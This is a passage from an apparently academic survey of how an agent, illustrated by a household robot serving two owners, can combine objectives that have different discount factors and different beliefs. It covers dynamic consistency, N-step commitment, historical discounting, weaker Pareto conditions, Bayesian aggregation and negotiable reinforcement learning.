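where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights and r₁ and r₂ are the original rewards. This reward is Markovian on the augmented state, and the agent discounts it by γ_Σ. After t steps with constant discount factors, y₁ is (γ₁/γ_Σ)ᵗ. Discounting by γ_Σᵗ cancels the denominator and leaves w₁γ₁ᵗr₁, which is Alice's original contribution to the weighted sum.

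The stored numbers don't depend on the starting weights, so a designer can change those weights without changing how the agent tracks these numbers. If all discount factors are constant, the agent can compute every yᵢ from the number of steps taken.

Operations researchers already knew the version with constant discount factors. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, describe how a sum of rewards with different discount factors becomes a standard discounted problem once the state includes a step counter. They studied such sums for practical reasons. For example, a manufacturer's costs may fall as its workers learn and also as its components get cheaper, and the two declines may happen at different rates.

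A step counter makes the set of states infinite, which could make an optimal policy hard to compute. But *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that if there are finitely many original states and actions, some optimal policy stops depending on the counter after a certain time, and it gives an algorithm for finding one. The procrastinator's policy stops depending on the counter after one step.

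This result requires every objective to discount the future. Feinberg and Shwartz note that if one objective is a long-run average, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose work counts only through its average reward per day. Playing for N days and then working for ever gives an average of 0.3 from work and a return of 1 − 0.5ᴺ from play. Each extra day of play raises the total towards 1.3 without reaching it, but playing for ever gives a total of 1.

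### Choosing the aggregate discount factor

The axioms determine the ratio of the weights after each step but leave γ_Σ open. Pitis mentions several ways to set it. A designer can use the highest individual discount factor, or choose γ_Σ so that the weights always add up to 1. The designer can also return to the imagined choice before the agent begins and rank prospects with different histories directly, which would determine γ_Σ.

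In Alcalá's model the weights add up to 1, so γ_Σ is the weighted average of the individual discount factors. In the work and play example with equal starting weights, it rises from 0.70 towards 0.9 as the weight shifts to work. Alcalá shows that this average is the discount factor for a group's total consumption only if individual utility is logarithmic, so even within one model the group's discount factor depends on the quantity being discounted.

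All these choices lead to the same behaviour because γ_Σ rescales all the weights together, but they differ when someone compares prospects that begin after different histories. The table shows the value of working forever, starting on the first day or after ten days, with initial weights of 0.5 each.

| Choice of γ_Σ | Value on the first day | Value after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.50 | 0.52 |
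| Highest individual factor, 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Weights add up to 1 | 1.50 | 2.99 |

The plan is the same in every cell, but after ten days its value has fallen by about two thirds, stayed the same, or almost doubled. The procrastinator never has to make this comparison, but a designer must make it to weigh the agent's preferences on one date against its preferences on another. Pitis calls the choice of γ_Σ a normative question, leaves it unanswered, and warns against accepting a method merely because it seems to work.

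### An investment with two owners

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, take the sum of everyone's discounted returns as given and ask how hard it is to maximise. Their main example is a hotel with two owners. Each owner earns $3 million a year from the hotel as it is. If they expand it, each pays $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. Both owners always receive the same amount, but one has a discount factor of 2/3 and the other 1/3.

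| When they invest | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The patient owner would like to invest at once and the impatient one never. The total is highest if they wait two years. (The paper's appendix gives this total as 14.2, but its formula gives 14.11.)

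If the owners recalculated every year with equal weights, they would always decide to wait two more years and never invest. Under the update rule, the impatient owner's share of the weight falls from 50 to 20 per cent in two years. Investing at once is then better than waiting, so they carry out the plan.

A memoryless policy can't count the years. Without randomisation, its only options are to invest at once or never, so its best total is 13.5. Bahmani and colleagues point out that a policy that decides at random each year can reach 13.67. They print the probability of waiting as 1/4, but this appears to be a slip. If the owners wait with probability q each year, the value for an owner who would get I by investing at once, and whose discount factor is λ, is

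(3q + (1 − q)I) / (1 − qλ).

With q = 3/4, this gives 10 for the patient owner and 3.67 for the impatient one, for a total of 13.67. With q = 1/4, the total is 13.25, less than if they never invested. The best q is about 0.81, which gives a total of 13.68. Randomising every year amounts to a lottery over how long to wait, so its total can't exceed the 14.11 from the best waiting time.

### Why memoryless policies are harder to optimise

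Settling for a memoryless policy, which may be slightly worse, does not in general make computation easier. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all such problems would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This remains true with only two people who always receive identical rewards, whether or not the policy may randomise.

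Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a decision process. The puzzle is to determine whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a formula contains at least one true statement. In the decision process, each statement has its own state, which the agent can reach by a short path or a longer one. There it chooses between a loss now with gains forever after, and a gain now with losses forever after. With discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4, the first option has the higher total after the longer path and the second after the short path. An agent with a step counter chooses differently in the two cases, but a memoryless agent has to make the same choice after either path. Finding the best combination of the memoryless agent's choices amounts to solving the puzzle.

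With memory, the problem is much easier. The algorithm of Bahmani and colleagues first finds the best policy for the most patient person, using the other people's interests to break ties in order of patience. The agent will eventually follow this policy. The algorithm then calculates what each person would gain or lose if the agent departed from it for one step.

In the hotel example, the eventual policy is to invest. The patient owner loses 0.67 from a year's delay, and the impatient owner gains 1.67. If the delay occurs j years later, the loss is multiplied by (2/3)ʲ and the gain by (1/3)ʲ. The net benefit is 1.00 for the first year of waiting, 0.11 for the second and −0.11 for the third, and it stays negative after that. The algorithm therefore only has to examine the first two years, working backwards from the end of the second.

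*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* had already shown that the agent can eventually settle on a memoryless policy. Bahmani and colleagues, who don't cite that work, bound how long this takes. If the discount factors are "reasonably spaced", the number of steps, and with it the running time, grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. "Reasonably spaced" means that, for neighbouring discount factors λ > μ, 1/(λ/μ − 1) is at most some polynomial in the size of the problem.

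The paper illustrates what can happen otherwise with the discount factors n/(2n − 1) and (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which get closer together as n grows. For n = 10 they are about 0.526 and 0.524, and the algorithm has to look 762 steps ahead. For n = 100 it has to look 120,324 steps ahead. For n = 1,000 the paper prints 165,953,878, but its formula gives about 16.6 million, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the number of steps by more than a hundred.

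These figures are for an exactly optimal policy, so they matter less in practice than they might seem to. With discount factors this close to 0.5, a reward a hundred steps away is worth only about 10⁻³⁰ of what it would be worth now. A designer who accepts a tiny loss could stop looking ahead long before the 120,324th step.

Bahmani and colleagues also timed the algorithm on randomly generated problems, on a desktop computer with about 8 GB of memory. With two people and two actions per state, the running time grew linearly with the number of states, from 2 to 2,000. The algorithm remained practical in a test with six people and up to 100,000 states, but the published curve excludes the time spent finding the eventual policy, which was most of the total on large problems. With 30 states and two people, a run took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, and about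 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other.

A ratio of 1.32 isn't especially close, since discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 have a ratio of only 1.04. Another test, with up to 101 people, included neighbouring discount factors closer than that, and the running time still grew only polynomially with the number of people. All the tests gave the algorithm the exact rewards and probabilities of moving between states. A household robot would have to learn both from experience, and the experiments don't measure how much harder that becomes when the state includes a step counter.

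## Whether today's preferences should bind the future

A robot that follows the update rule gives Bob only 5 per cent of the weight after five evenings, because dynamic consistency prevents it from revising the ranking it made on the first evening. According to Pitis, the economists John Ferejohn and Talbot Page showed more generally in 1978 that dynamic consistency in the form of Koopmans's stationarity, together with some mild axioms, implies a first-period dictatorship, in which the preferences of the first period decide for all time. Pitis remarks that this is, in a sense, the definition of dynamic consistency.

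The dictatorship does no harm as long as people keep the preferences they had in the first period. But suppose Bob retires in the robot's third year and becomes as patient as Alice. A robot bound by its first evening's ranking would still use a discount factor of 0.5 for him, and his weight would stay close to zero. A lodger who moved in that year would have no weight at all, unless that ranking had already accounted for lodgers. Pitis, who is thinking of AI systems that serve several generations, concludes that one generation shouldn't be bound by the preferences of its ancestors.

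### Giving every period a say

A common remedy treats every period as a separate generation, with its own preferences about the whole future, and combines all these preferences once. The result is a single ranking, so it is still dynamically consistent, but the first generation now acts on behalf of all the others. If the ranking also satisfies strong Pareto, Harsanyi's theorem implies that every generation has a positive weight.

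With infinitely many generations, this helps less than it seems to. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The weights must have a finite sum, because otherwise a future in which everyone has a utility of 1 would have infinite value. If the first generation has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, the first ten have 99.9 per cent of the total weight. All later generations together can change a future's total by at most 0.001, so they can't reverse the ranking of two futures whose totals over the first ten generations differ by more than that. Pitis calls this a finite-prefix dictatorship and considers it not much better than a first-period dictatorship.

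That judgment seems too harsh for some weights. If the weight falls by 0.1 per cent per generation, the first 6,900 or so generations hold 99.9 per cent of the total. Later generations still decide close comparisons, so no fixed number of generations decides every comparison. The argument also applies only if the future is infinite. A robot that will run for ten years can give each of its 3,650 days the same weight.

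When the future is infinite, equal treatment conflicts with strong Pareto, a result that Pitis credits to Luc Lauwers and Graciela Chichilnisky. Suppose the generations' utilities alternate forever between 1 and 0, and a policy raises one generation from 0 to 1. Strong Pareto ranks the new stream of utilities higher. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and equal treatment requires ranking them equally.

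One can weaken equal treatment to cover only rearrangements of finitely many generations. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) cites several proofs that the conflict remains for any ranking that assigns a number to every stream, as expected-utility rankings do. The overtaking criterion, which dates from 1965, avoids the conflict by comparing running totals. It ranks one stream at least as high as another if, from some date on, the first stream's running total is never lower than the second's. But two running totals can keep overtaking each other forever, and the criterion then leaves the streams unranked, which violates completeness.

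Pitis shows a related conflict in the work and play example. A designer who wants to be neutral between days could maximise the average value across all of them. Working forever gives an average of 3.00. Playing on the first day and working ever after gives the same average, because one day makes no difference to an average over infinitely many. But playing first raises the first day's value from 3.00 to 3.20 and leaves the later days' values unchanged. Strong Pareto therefore requires the agent to prefer that plan, even though the two averages are equal.

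### The twins and the oil field

Millner and Heal defend dynamic consistency for a fixed group of people. In their example, twins inherit a fortune, and a planner gives half to Ada, who is impatient, and half to Bertha, who is patient. Suppose each half is $100,000, and each year Ada spends 20 per cent of what she has left and Bertha spends 5 per cent. Ignoring interest, after ten years Ada has about $10,700 and Bertha has about $59,900.

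A dynamically consistent planner moves no money between the sisters. A time-invariant planner sees the same two people with the same preferences as before, so it divides the remaining money equally again, taking about $24,600 from Bertha. Millner and Heal believe that most people would want Ada to take responsibility for her spending, and they suggest two justifications. The sisters may still draw satisfaction from what they consumed in the past, which fits the interpretation of the drifting weights as fixed weights on lifetime utility. Alternatively, the date of the bequest may be a morally important starting point even if neither sister cares about the past.

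The example is persuasive, but it only partly applies to the household robot. Ada lost her claim by spending her share, whereas Bob's weight falls whether or not he has received anything. If the robot breaks down for its first five evenings, Bob gets no dinners, and the update rule still leaves him with 5 per cent of the weight. The lifetime reading doesn't help him, because it counts a dinner on the sixth evening at one thirty-second of its value even if it is his first.

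Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, raise a similar objection using a society of two people, one of whom cares only about today. A dynamically consistent process that respects the Pareto principle may give this person plenty on the first day but must give him nothing afterwards. They doubt that a planner could keep to such a plan. They also point out that dynamic consistency alone is trivial to satisfy, since a planner can adopt any ranking on the first day and commit to it.

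Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, points out that when people consume separately, the drift towards the most patient person eventually leaves even those who are almost as patient with next to nothing to consume. Pakhnin concludes that Pareto optimality itself is problematic when people discount the future differently.

Millner and Heal imagine a nation that discovers an oil field large enough to last for generations. Its citizens disagree about how much to leave for their descendants, and those alive in each period decide how much to extract. A purely normative planner would add up the lifetime utilities of everyone who is ever born, which is dynamically consistent but requires living citizens to set aside their own views about what they owe the future. In practice, each generation will probably weigh the views of its own members afresh, so Millner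 and Heal concede that time invariance is the more plausible description of choices between generations. They don't claim that later generations ought to behave this way, so a designer can use their concession to predict what successive owners will ask of a robot, but not to decide whether the robot should comply.

### Committing for N steps

Pitis proposes two compromises that relax dynamic consistency slightly. Both work because an agent that discounts cares little about the distant future. In the work and play example, an agent that plays once and then works for 30 days has already secured a value of 3.09 for the first day, more than the 3.00 from always working, whatever happens afterwards. Working for 25 days is also enough.

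Under N-step commitment, the agent follows the update rule for N steps and then resets all the weights to their starting values. Each block of N steps has its own first-period dictator, which determines choices only within that block. The procrastinator would play on the first day of every block and work on the others. The table gives this plan's value on the first day and its average value over all days.

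| Length of block | Value on the first day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| 30 | 3.19 | 2.93 |
| No reset | 3.20 | 3.00 |

The average is 3 − 2/N, so every reset lowers it. With blocks of two days, both the playing days and the working days are worse off than if the agent always worked, which would give each a value of 3.00. Short blocks therefore bring back much of the procrastination that the update rule removed, and long blocks bring back the dictatorship.

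### Historical discounting

Pitis prefers a gradual version. Let yᵢ be the current weight of objective i and wᵢ the weight that the present generation would give it if it started afresh. After each step, the new weight is

yᵢ′ = η · yᵢ · γᵢ/γ_Σ + (1 − η) · wᵢ,

where η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is the ordinary update rule, and at η = 0 the agent starts afresh every day, as the procrastinator does. In between, the agent gradually forgets earlier generations. At η = 0.9, the influence of past weights halves about every 6.6 steps, in addition to the effect of the discount factors.

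Pitis illustrates the rule with an agent whose taste for play changes. Over the first ten steps, the weight on the original play objective falls steadily from 1 to 0, and the weight on a new one rises from 0 to 1. The new objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards a day of play with 0.5 only if the agent hasn't played in the previous nine days. Work keeps a weight of 1. The first three columns below are from Pitis. The last, derived from the same rewards, gives each plan's value to a decision maker on the eleventh day, when the change of taste is complete.

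| η | Best plan | Value on the first day | Value on the eleventh day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 | 3.201 |
| 0.30 | Play 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 | 3.201 |
| 0.50 | Play 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 | 3.249 |
| 0.90 | Play, work 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 | 3.181 |
| 0.95 | Play, work 23 days, then play every 10 days | 3.163 | 3.070 |
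| 0.98 | Play, work 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 | 3.004 |
| 1 | Play, then work for ever | 3.200 | 3.000 |

Pitis claims that historical discounting is Pareto efficient and also treats the preferences of the distant future equally. The second claim holds only in the long run. At η = 0.98, the agent eventually adopts the plan that later generations want, but only after working for 50 days, even though everyone from the eleventh day on would like it to play occasionally. The eleventh day's decision maker gains 0.004 over working forever, out of a possible 0.307. At η = 0.90 the gain is 0.181, and the first day's decision maker gives up only 3 per cent of its best value, which looks much fairer.

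The claim of efficiency, for which Pitis offers no proof, is false for low values of η. The original procrastinator, whose preferences never change, provides a counterexample when γ_Σ is 0.9. The weight on work then stays at 1, and the agent plays whenever the weight on play is above 0.6. At η = 0.5, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.78, then to 0.72, and levels off at 0.69, so the agent plays for ever. Every day then has a value of 1.00, whereas working for ever would give every day a value of 3.00. Efficiency requires η to be above 0.6 in this example, and the agent stops after a single day of play only if η is above 0.9. In Pitis's table, η = 0.5 looks harmless because the change of taste prevents this outcome.

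The rule also makes behaviour depend on γ_Σ, which had no effect on choices under the ordinary update rule. This is because the agent now adds fresh weights of a fixed size to inherited weights whose size depends on γ_Σ. At η = 0.65, if γ_Σ is 0.9, the procrastinator plays for three days and then works for ever, but if γ_Σ is 1, it plays for ever. A designer must therefore settle a normative question that Pitis left open before the rule determines what the agent does.

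All the evidence for historical discounting comes from this one toy problem, which has two actions, no uncertainty and one pattern of changing tastes. Pitis leaves closer study of the rule to future work.

### Weaker Pareto conditions

Some economists keep a single constant discount factor, which preserves all three conditions on rankings over time, and weaken the Pareto condition instead. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, object that the usual condition makes a planner follow any unanimous wish of the current generation, even a wish to ruin the environment for everyone who comes later. Their weaker condition, intergenerational Pareto, binds the planner only if everyone in all present and future generations agrees.

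On the first day, Alice and Bob both wanted the change of plan (+47, −140 and +100 over three days) that ruled out the compromise discount factor of 0.7, but on the second day neither would want it.

| Whose view | Value of the change | Possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, first day | 2 | 0.25 |
| Bob, first day | 2 | 0.75 |
| Alice, second day | −50 | 0.05 |
| Bob, second day | −90 | 0.05 |
| Alice, third day | 100 | 0.015 |
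| Bob, third day | 100 | 0.015 |

The weighted sum is −2, the same value the compromise gave. These weights reproduce a discount factor of 0.7 for every three-day stream, so the compromise now respects everyone's preferences.

Feng and Ke assume that each person lives for one period and has descendants who share their tastes and way of discounting. If everybody also has the same utility for each period's consumption, and each person's discount factor is constant, the planner can satisfy intergenerational Pareto and give everyone a positive weight exactly when the planner's discount factor is above the least patient person's. For Alice and Bob, that would allow any discount factor above 0.5.

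But Alice and Bob want different things, and Feng and Ke's main result is that the bound then generally rises to the most patient person's discount factor. To see why, suppose only Alice cares about the garden. If today's Alice has a weight of 1, her preferences alone give tomorrow's garden a weight of 0.9, and tomorrow's Alice can only add to this. So the robot's discount factor for the garden must be above 0.9, and the robot has to use the same factor for Bob's dinners. Feng and Ke conclude that their result supports discounting the future very little.

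Hayashi and Lombardi weaken the condition in another way. Their consensus Pareto condition requires the planner to accept a change only if each person would gain from it under every member's discount factor. Alice, who is patient, and Bob, who is not, must therefore both gain whichever of their two discount factors is used. Hayashi and Lombardi prove that if people's tastes are sufficiently diverse and their discount factors all differ, the planner's utility for each period is a weighted average of the individual utilities, but the planner must use one member's discount factor.

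If the rule also ignores who holds which preferences, and small changes in those preferences never cause abrupt changes in the result, the weights must be equal. The planner must also always pick the discount factor at the same position in the order from least to most patient, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. For Alice and Bob, the planner can still use 0.5 or 0.9 but not 0.7. Hayashi and Lombardi acknowledge that this somewhat resembles dictatorship, although the group can choose whose patience to adopt.

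They justify the condition by arguing that people aren't fully responsible for how patient they are, because upbringing and economic circumstances shape it. A society therefore need not endorse an agreement that exists only because its members discount the future at different rates. But such agreements can be valuable. Suppose a dinner is worth 1 to Bob tonight and 1.5 tomorrow, and gardening is worth 1 to Alice tonight and 1.3 tomorrow, when the soil will be drier.

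| Schedule | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Garden tonight, cook tomorrow | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cook tonight, garden tomorrow | 1.17 | 1.00 |

Both owners prefer the robot to cook tonight. A robot with equal weights and a single discount factor δ values gardening first at 1 + 1.5δ and cooking first at 1 + 1.3δ, so it gardens tonight whatever δ is. It satisfies both weaker Pareto conditions but chooses a schedule that neither owner wants. Feng and Ke could defend this choice for successive generations, because tomorrow's Bob would be a different person who wants his dinner. The defence is much weaker when Bob is one person who has already said which schedule he prefers.

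### Caution about the right discount factor

If the disagreement is between experts, a planner may want to avoid serious mistakes rather than please everyone. Dong-Xuan and Bich cite a 2001 survey by Martin Weitzman in which economists' discount rates for long-term projects averaged 3.96 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. A benefit in a hundred years keeps 36 per cent of its value at a rate one standard deviation below the average, but only about 0.1 per cent at a rate one standard deviation above it.

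Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique examined three rules for such cases in 2018. According to Feng and Ke's summary of an earlier draft, the first ranks one stream above another only if it is better at every discount rate, the second takes a weighted average of the discount functions, and the third evaluates each stream at the most pessimistic rate in a set. Dong-Xuan and Bich describe a version of the third that uses the most pessimistic weights instead. The second rule is the familiar sum and has all the same problems over time. The first can't rank the change of plan described above, because its value is positive at 0.5 and 0.9 but negative at 0.7.

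Dong-Xuan and Bich generalize the pessimistic rule. They value a stream of utilities x₀, x₁, x₂, … at the lowest value, over all discount factors δ, of

(1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …) + c(δ).

The penalty c(δ) represents distrust of the discount factor δ. A discount factor with no penalty counts fully, and an infinite penalty excludes it. The main new axiom requires any project that improves on the status quo to remain an improvement if it starts one period later. If the planner also respects unanimous expert opinion, only the discount factors the experts recommend can matter. A more general version also allows ways of valuing streams without discounting, which gives the distant future some influence.

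The planner's preferences violate independence. Suppose the planner trusts only the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9, without a penalty for either. A reward of 10 today and nothing later ties with a reward of 1 every day, because the lower value of each is 1. Now mix each evenly with a reward of 1 every day from tomorrow. The mixtures are worth 0.95 and 0.75 respectively, so the tie is broken. Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge that their planner is also dynamically inconsistent.

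| Rule | Condition it weakens | Discount factor for Alice (0.9) and Bob (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Intergenerational Pareto (Feng and Ke) | Pareto, by also consulting future generations | Above 0.9, or above 0.5 if they have the same tastes |
| Consensus Pareto (Hayashi and Lombardi) | Pareto, by testing gains at everyone's discount factor | 0.5 or 0.9 |
| Dominance (Chambers and Echenique) | Completeness | None |
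| Variational discounting (Dong-Xuan and Bich) | Independence and dynamic consistency | Whichever gives the lowest value after penalties |

### Planning around one's own departures

An agent can also keep its inconsistent preferences and plan around them, as the economist Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s. In Pakhnin's terms, a naive planner chooses the plan that looks best today and expects to follow it. A sophisticated planner chooses the best plan among those it would actually follow, treating its later selves as players in a game.

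Sophistication doesn't always help. In Bahmani and colleagues' hotel example, any delay, even an endless one, has a higher total than expanding at once. Owners who weigh their interests equally every year therefore never expand, even if they foresee this. They can carry out the best plan only if their decision in the first year binds them in later years.

The outcome changes if the expanded hotel earns each owner $6.4 million a year instead of $6 million.

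| Years until they expand | Total value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.00 |
| 1 | 14.60 |
| 2 | 14.49 |
| 3 | 14.24 |
| 4 | 14.02 |
| 5 | 13.86 |
| Never | 13.50 |

Naive owners always plan to expand next year and never do. Sophisticated owners know that if they would otherwise wait five years, they will expand at once, since 14.00 is more than 13.86. If the wait would be four years or less, they prefer to wait. They can therefore settle on a plan to expand in every fifth year if they haven't already. The first such year can be any of the first five, so there are five stable plans, all better than never expanding. But the owners would always prefer to expand next year, so they would favour a different plan each year.

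Recent mathematical work has found the same difficulty in more complex settings. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023) studies a planner who must decide when to stop a random process, such as the price of an asset, for a group whose members have different discount rates. There can be many stable plans, and in some of the paper's examples none is best from every starting point. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) applies the approach to a firm that pays dividends to shareholders with different discount rates, and notes that the planner is inconsistent even if it simply averages their values.

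This kind of planning can protect impatient people from the drift in the weights. Pakhnin reports a 2016 result by Jean-Pierre Drugeon and Bertrand Wigniolle for people who have equal weights and differ only in patience. Under a sophisticated planner, they consume equal amounts in each period, so nobody starves, and their discount factors affect only the group's total consumption. But equal consumption prevents Bob from consuming more now in exchange for letting Alice consume more later, a trade both would welcome today.

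## Objectives that come with different beliefs

So far Alice and Bob have wanted different things but agreed about what each plan would probably lead to. Now suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain on Saturday is 80 per cent and Bob thinks it is 30 per cent. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities.

Economists usually describe such choices with a model that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, for example "garden on Sunday if Saturday is wet, otherwise cook". Anyone whose ranking of acts satisfies Savage's axioms ranks them by expected utility, and the ranking determines a single subjective probability for each event. A robot that satisfies the axioms must therefore have its own probability of rain.

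### Why the weighted sum fails

Suppose Alice, Bob and the robot all satisfy the axioms and agree that a certain coin is fair. When a toss of this coin decides between two acts, they all assign each act the same probability, so Harsanyi's proof still applies to acts. Under Pareto indifference, the robot's value for an act must be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values for it. Suppose also that both weights are 1, only Alice cares about gardening, and only Bob cares about cooking.

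| What the robot does on Sunday | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Garden if Saturday was wet, otherwise nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cook | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cook if Saturday was wet, otherwise nothing | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first two rows imply that the robot assigns rain a probability of 80 per cent, and the last two imply 30 per cent. Changing the weights doesn't remove this contradiction, because a weight multiplies both rows of a pair by the same number. The argument has the same form as the proof that ruled out different discount factors, with probabilities in place of discount factors. The contradiction disappears if the robot ignores one owner. It also disappears if the owners have the same utilities, in which case the robot can use an average of their forecasts.

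Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, proved an early result of this kind about group procedures. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. Under these assumptions, the group's beliefs must always be those of one member.

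*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) considers one fixed group, where the preferences of each member and of the group satisfy Savage's axioms. It doesn't assume that the group combines beliefs and values separately. The result depends on affine independence, meaning that no member's utility (or probability) function is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant.

- Under Pareto indifference, if the utilities are independent, the aggregate's probabilities must be those of one member. If the probabilities are independent, its utilities must be those of one member, apart from scale, zero point and possibly sign.
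- Under strong Pareto and a minimal amount of agreement, no aggregate exists in either case, unless the members have identical probabilities in the first or identical utilities in the second.

For example, if a lodger shares Alice's forecasts but has different tastes, the robot can serve both him and Alice, but it must ignore Bob. Mongin (1993), an earlier version with the same title, notes that less trivial solutions may exist without independence.

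Mongin later examined another way to avoid the impossibility, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. Savage's axioms make the utility of an outcome the same in every state, and the impossibility disappears without that requirement. The robot in the table could then give rain a probability of 50 per cent. It could value gardening at 1.6 after a wet Saturday and 0.4 after a dry one, and cooking at 0.6 and 1.4. It would act as if the weather determined how much each owner counts. But its choices would fit a probability of 80 per cent equally well if the utilities were different, so the robot no longer has a definite belief about rain. Mongin finds that the impossibility returns under a theory that restores definite beliefs, although the proof needs stronger technical assumptions and covers only some of the states.

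### Unanimity for opposite reasons

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler blame the Pareto condition, using the example of a duel between two gentlemen, either of whom can back out.

| Outcome | First man | Second man | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second man wins | −5 | 1 | −4 |

If each man is 85 per cent sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel and prefers it to no duel. They can't both be right, since their chances of winning would add up to 170 per cent. Their payoffs sum to −4 whoever wins, so the duel is worse in total than no duel, whatever the odds. But the usual Pareto condition requires society to prefer the duel, because both men do. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that society should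 forbid it.

The name for such cases, spurious unanimity, comes from *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), which was written in 1997. It describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their old way of life, which they would welcome. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge, and that the two groups' reasons for their preferences conflict. The observer has no reason to oppose the bridge either, so the argument doesn't determine what to do.

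Such cases are common in Savage's model. If two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they agree for opposite reasons on infinitely many pairs of acts.

### Applying the Pareto condition only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict Pareto indifference to acts for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that this restricted condition holds if and only if society's utilities are a linear combination of individual utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of individual probabilities. The robot can then average the forecasts and combine the utilities separately. Weighting the forecasts equally gives a 55 per cent chance of rain.

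A condition about agreed probabilities restricts even what the robot may believe about rain, on which Alice and Bob disagree. Suppose their probabilities that a train will be late are the same as their probabilities for rain, 80 per cent for Alice and 30 per cent for Bob. The robot is offered a bet that wins the household a prize if a fair coin lands heads and it rains, or if the coin lands tails and the train is on time. Alice's chance of winning is half of 80 per cent plus half of 20 per cent, and Bob's is half of 30 per cent plus half of 70 per cent. Both chances are 50 per cent, so each owner is indifferent between this bet and the opposite one, and the robot must be too. This requires the robot to consider rain and a late train equally likely. Its probability for an event therefore depends only on the owners' two probabilities, much as the aggregate value in Harsanyi's proof depends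 only on their two values.

The theorem doesn't determine the coefficients. Some may be negative, or one person may receive all the weight, unless the designer adds stronger conditions.

Even probabilities that people agree on can mislead when they have different information. Suppose the robot has to find a key that is in the hall, the kitchen or the garage. Alice has searched the hall and Bob the garage, both without success, so each gives the kitchen a probability of 50 per cent. Any average of their forecasts is 50 per cent, but their combined information shows that the key is in the kitchen. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises an objection of this kind to the restricted condition. It also points out that anyone who knows the individuals' beliefs well enough to apply the condition can already pool their information. Here, Alice's probability of zero for the hall and Bob's for the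 garage reveal where each has looked.

In an example from Mongin, the shared judgement is wrong. An urn contains mostly black balls and, say, 10 per cent white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and both report that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Anyone who had drawn a black ball would have called an even number more likely, so both must have drawn white balls, and the number is two. If they had heard each other's reports, they would have corrected themselves.

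Averaging has another defect when new evidence arrives. Suppose a barometer falls, and both owners think a fall is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Alice's probability of rain rises to 92 per cent and Bob's to 56 per cent. The robot's new probability should not depend on whether it combines their forecasts before or after this observation, but with averaging it does.

| Rule, with equal weights | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
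|---|---|---|
| Average | 78.6% | 74.3% |
| Geometric pooling | 79.7% | 79.7% |

Geometric pooling raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to 1. It would also find the key, because one owner has already given each of the other rooms a probability of zero. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that if a group's preferences follow expected utility and evolve by Bayesian updating, and its aggregation rule is continuous and minimally Paretian, then the group must combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically.

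### Negotiable reinforcement learning

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) keeps the Pareto condition for every policy and measures each policy's value to a person using that person's own beliefs. The paper's example also involves a robot owned by Alice and Bob. The robot must divide a cake that is worth 30 to whoever gets all of it, 20 to each if they share it, and 0 to anyone who gets none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

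| Policy | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Share the cake | 20 | 20 |
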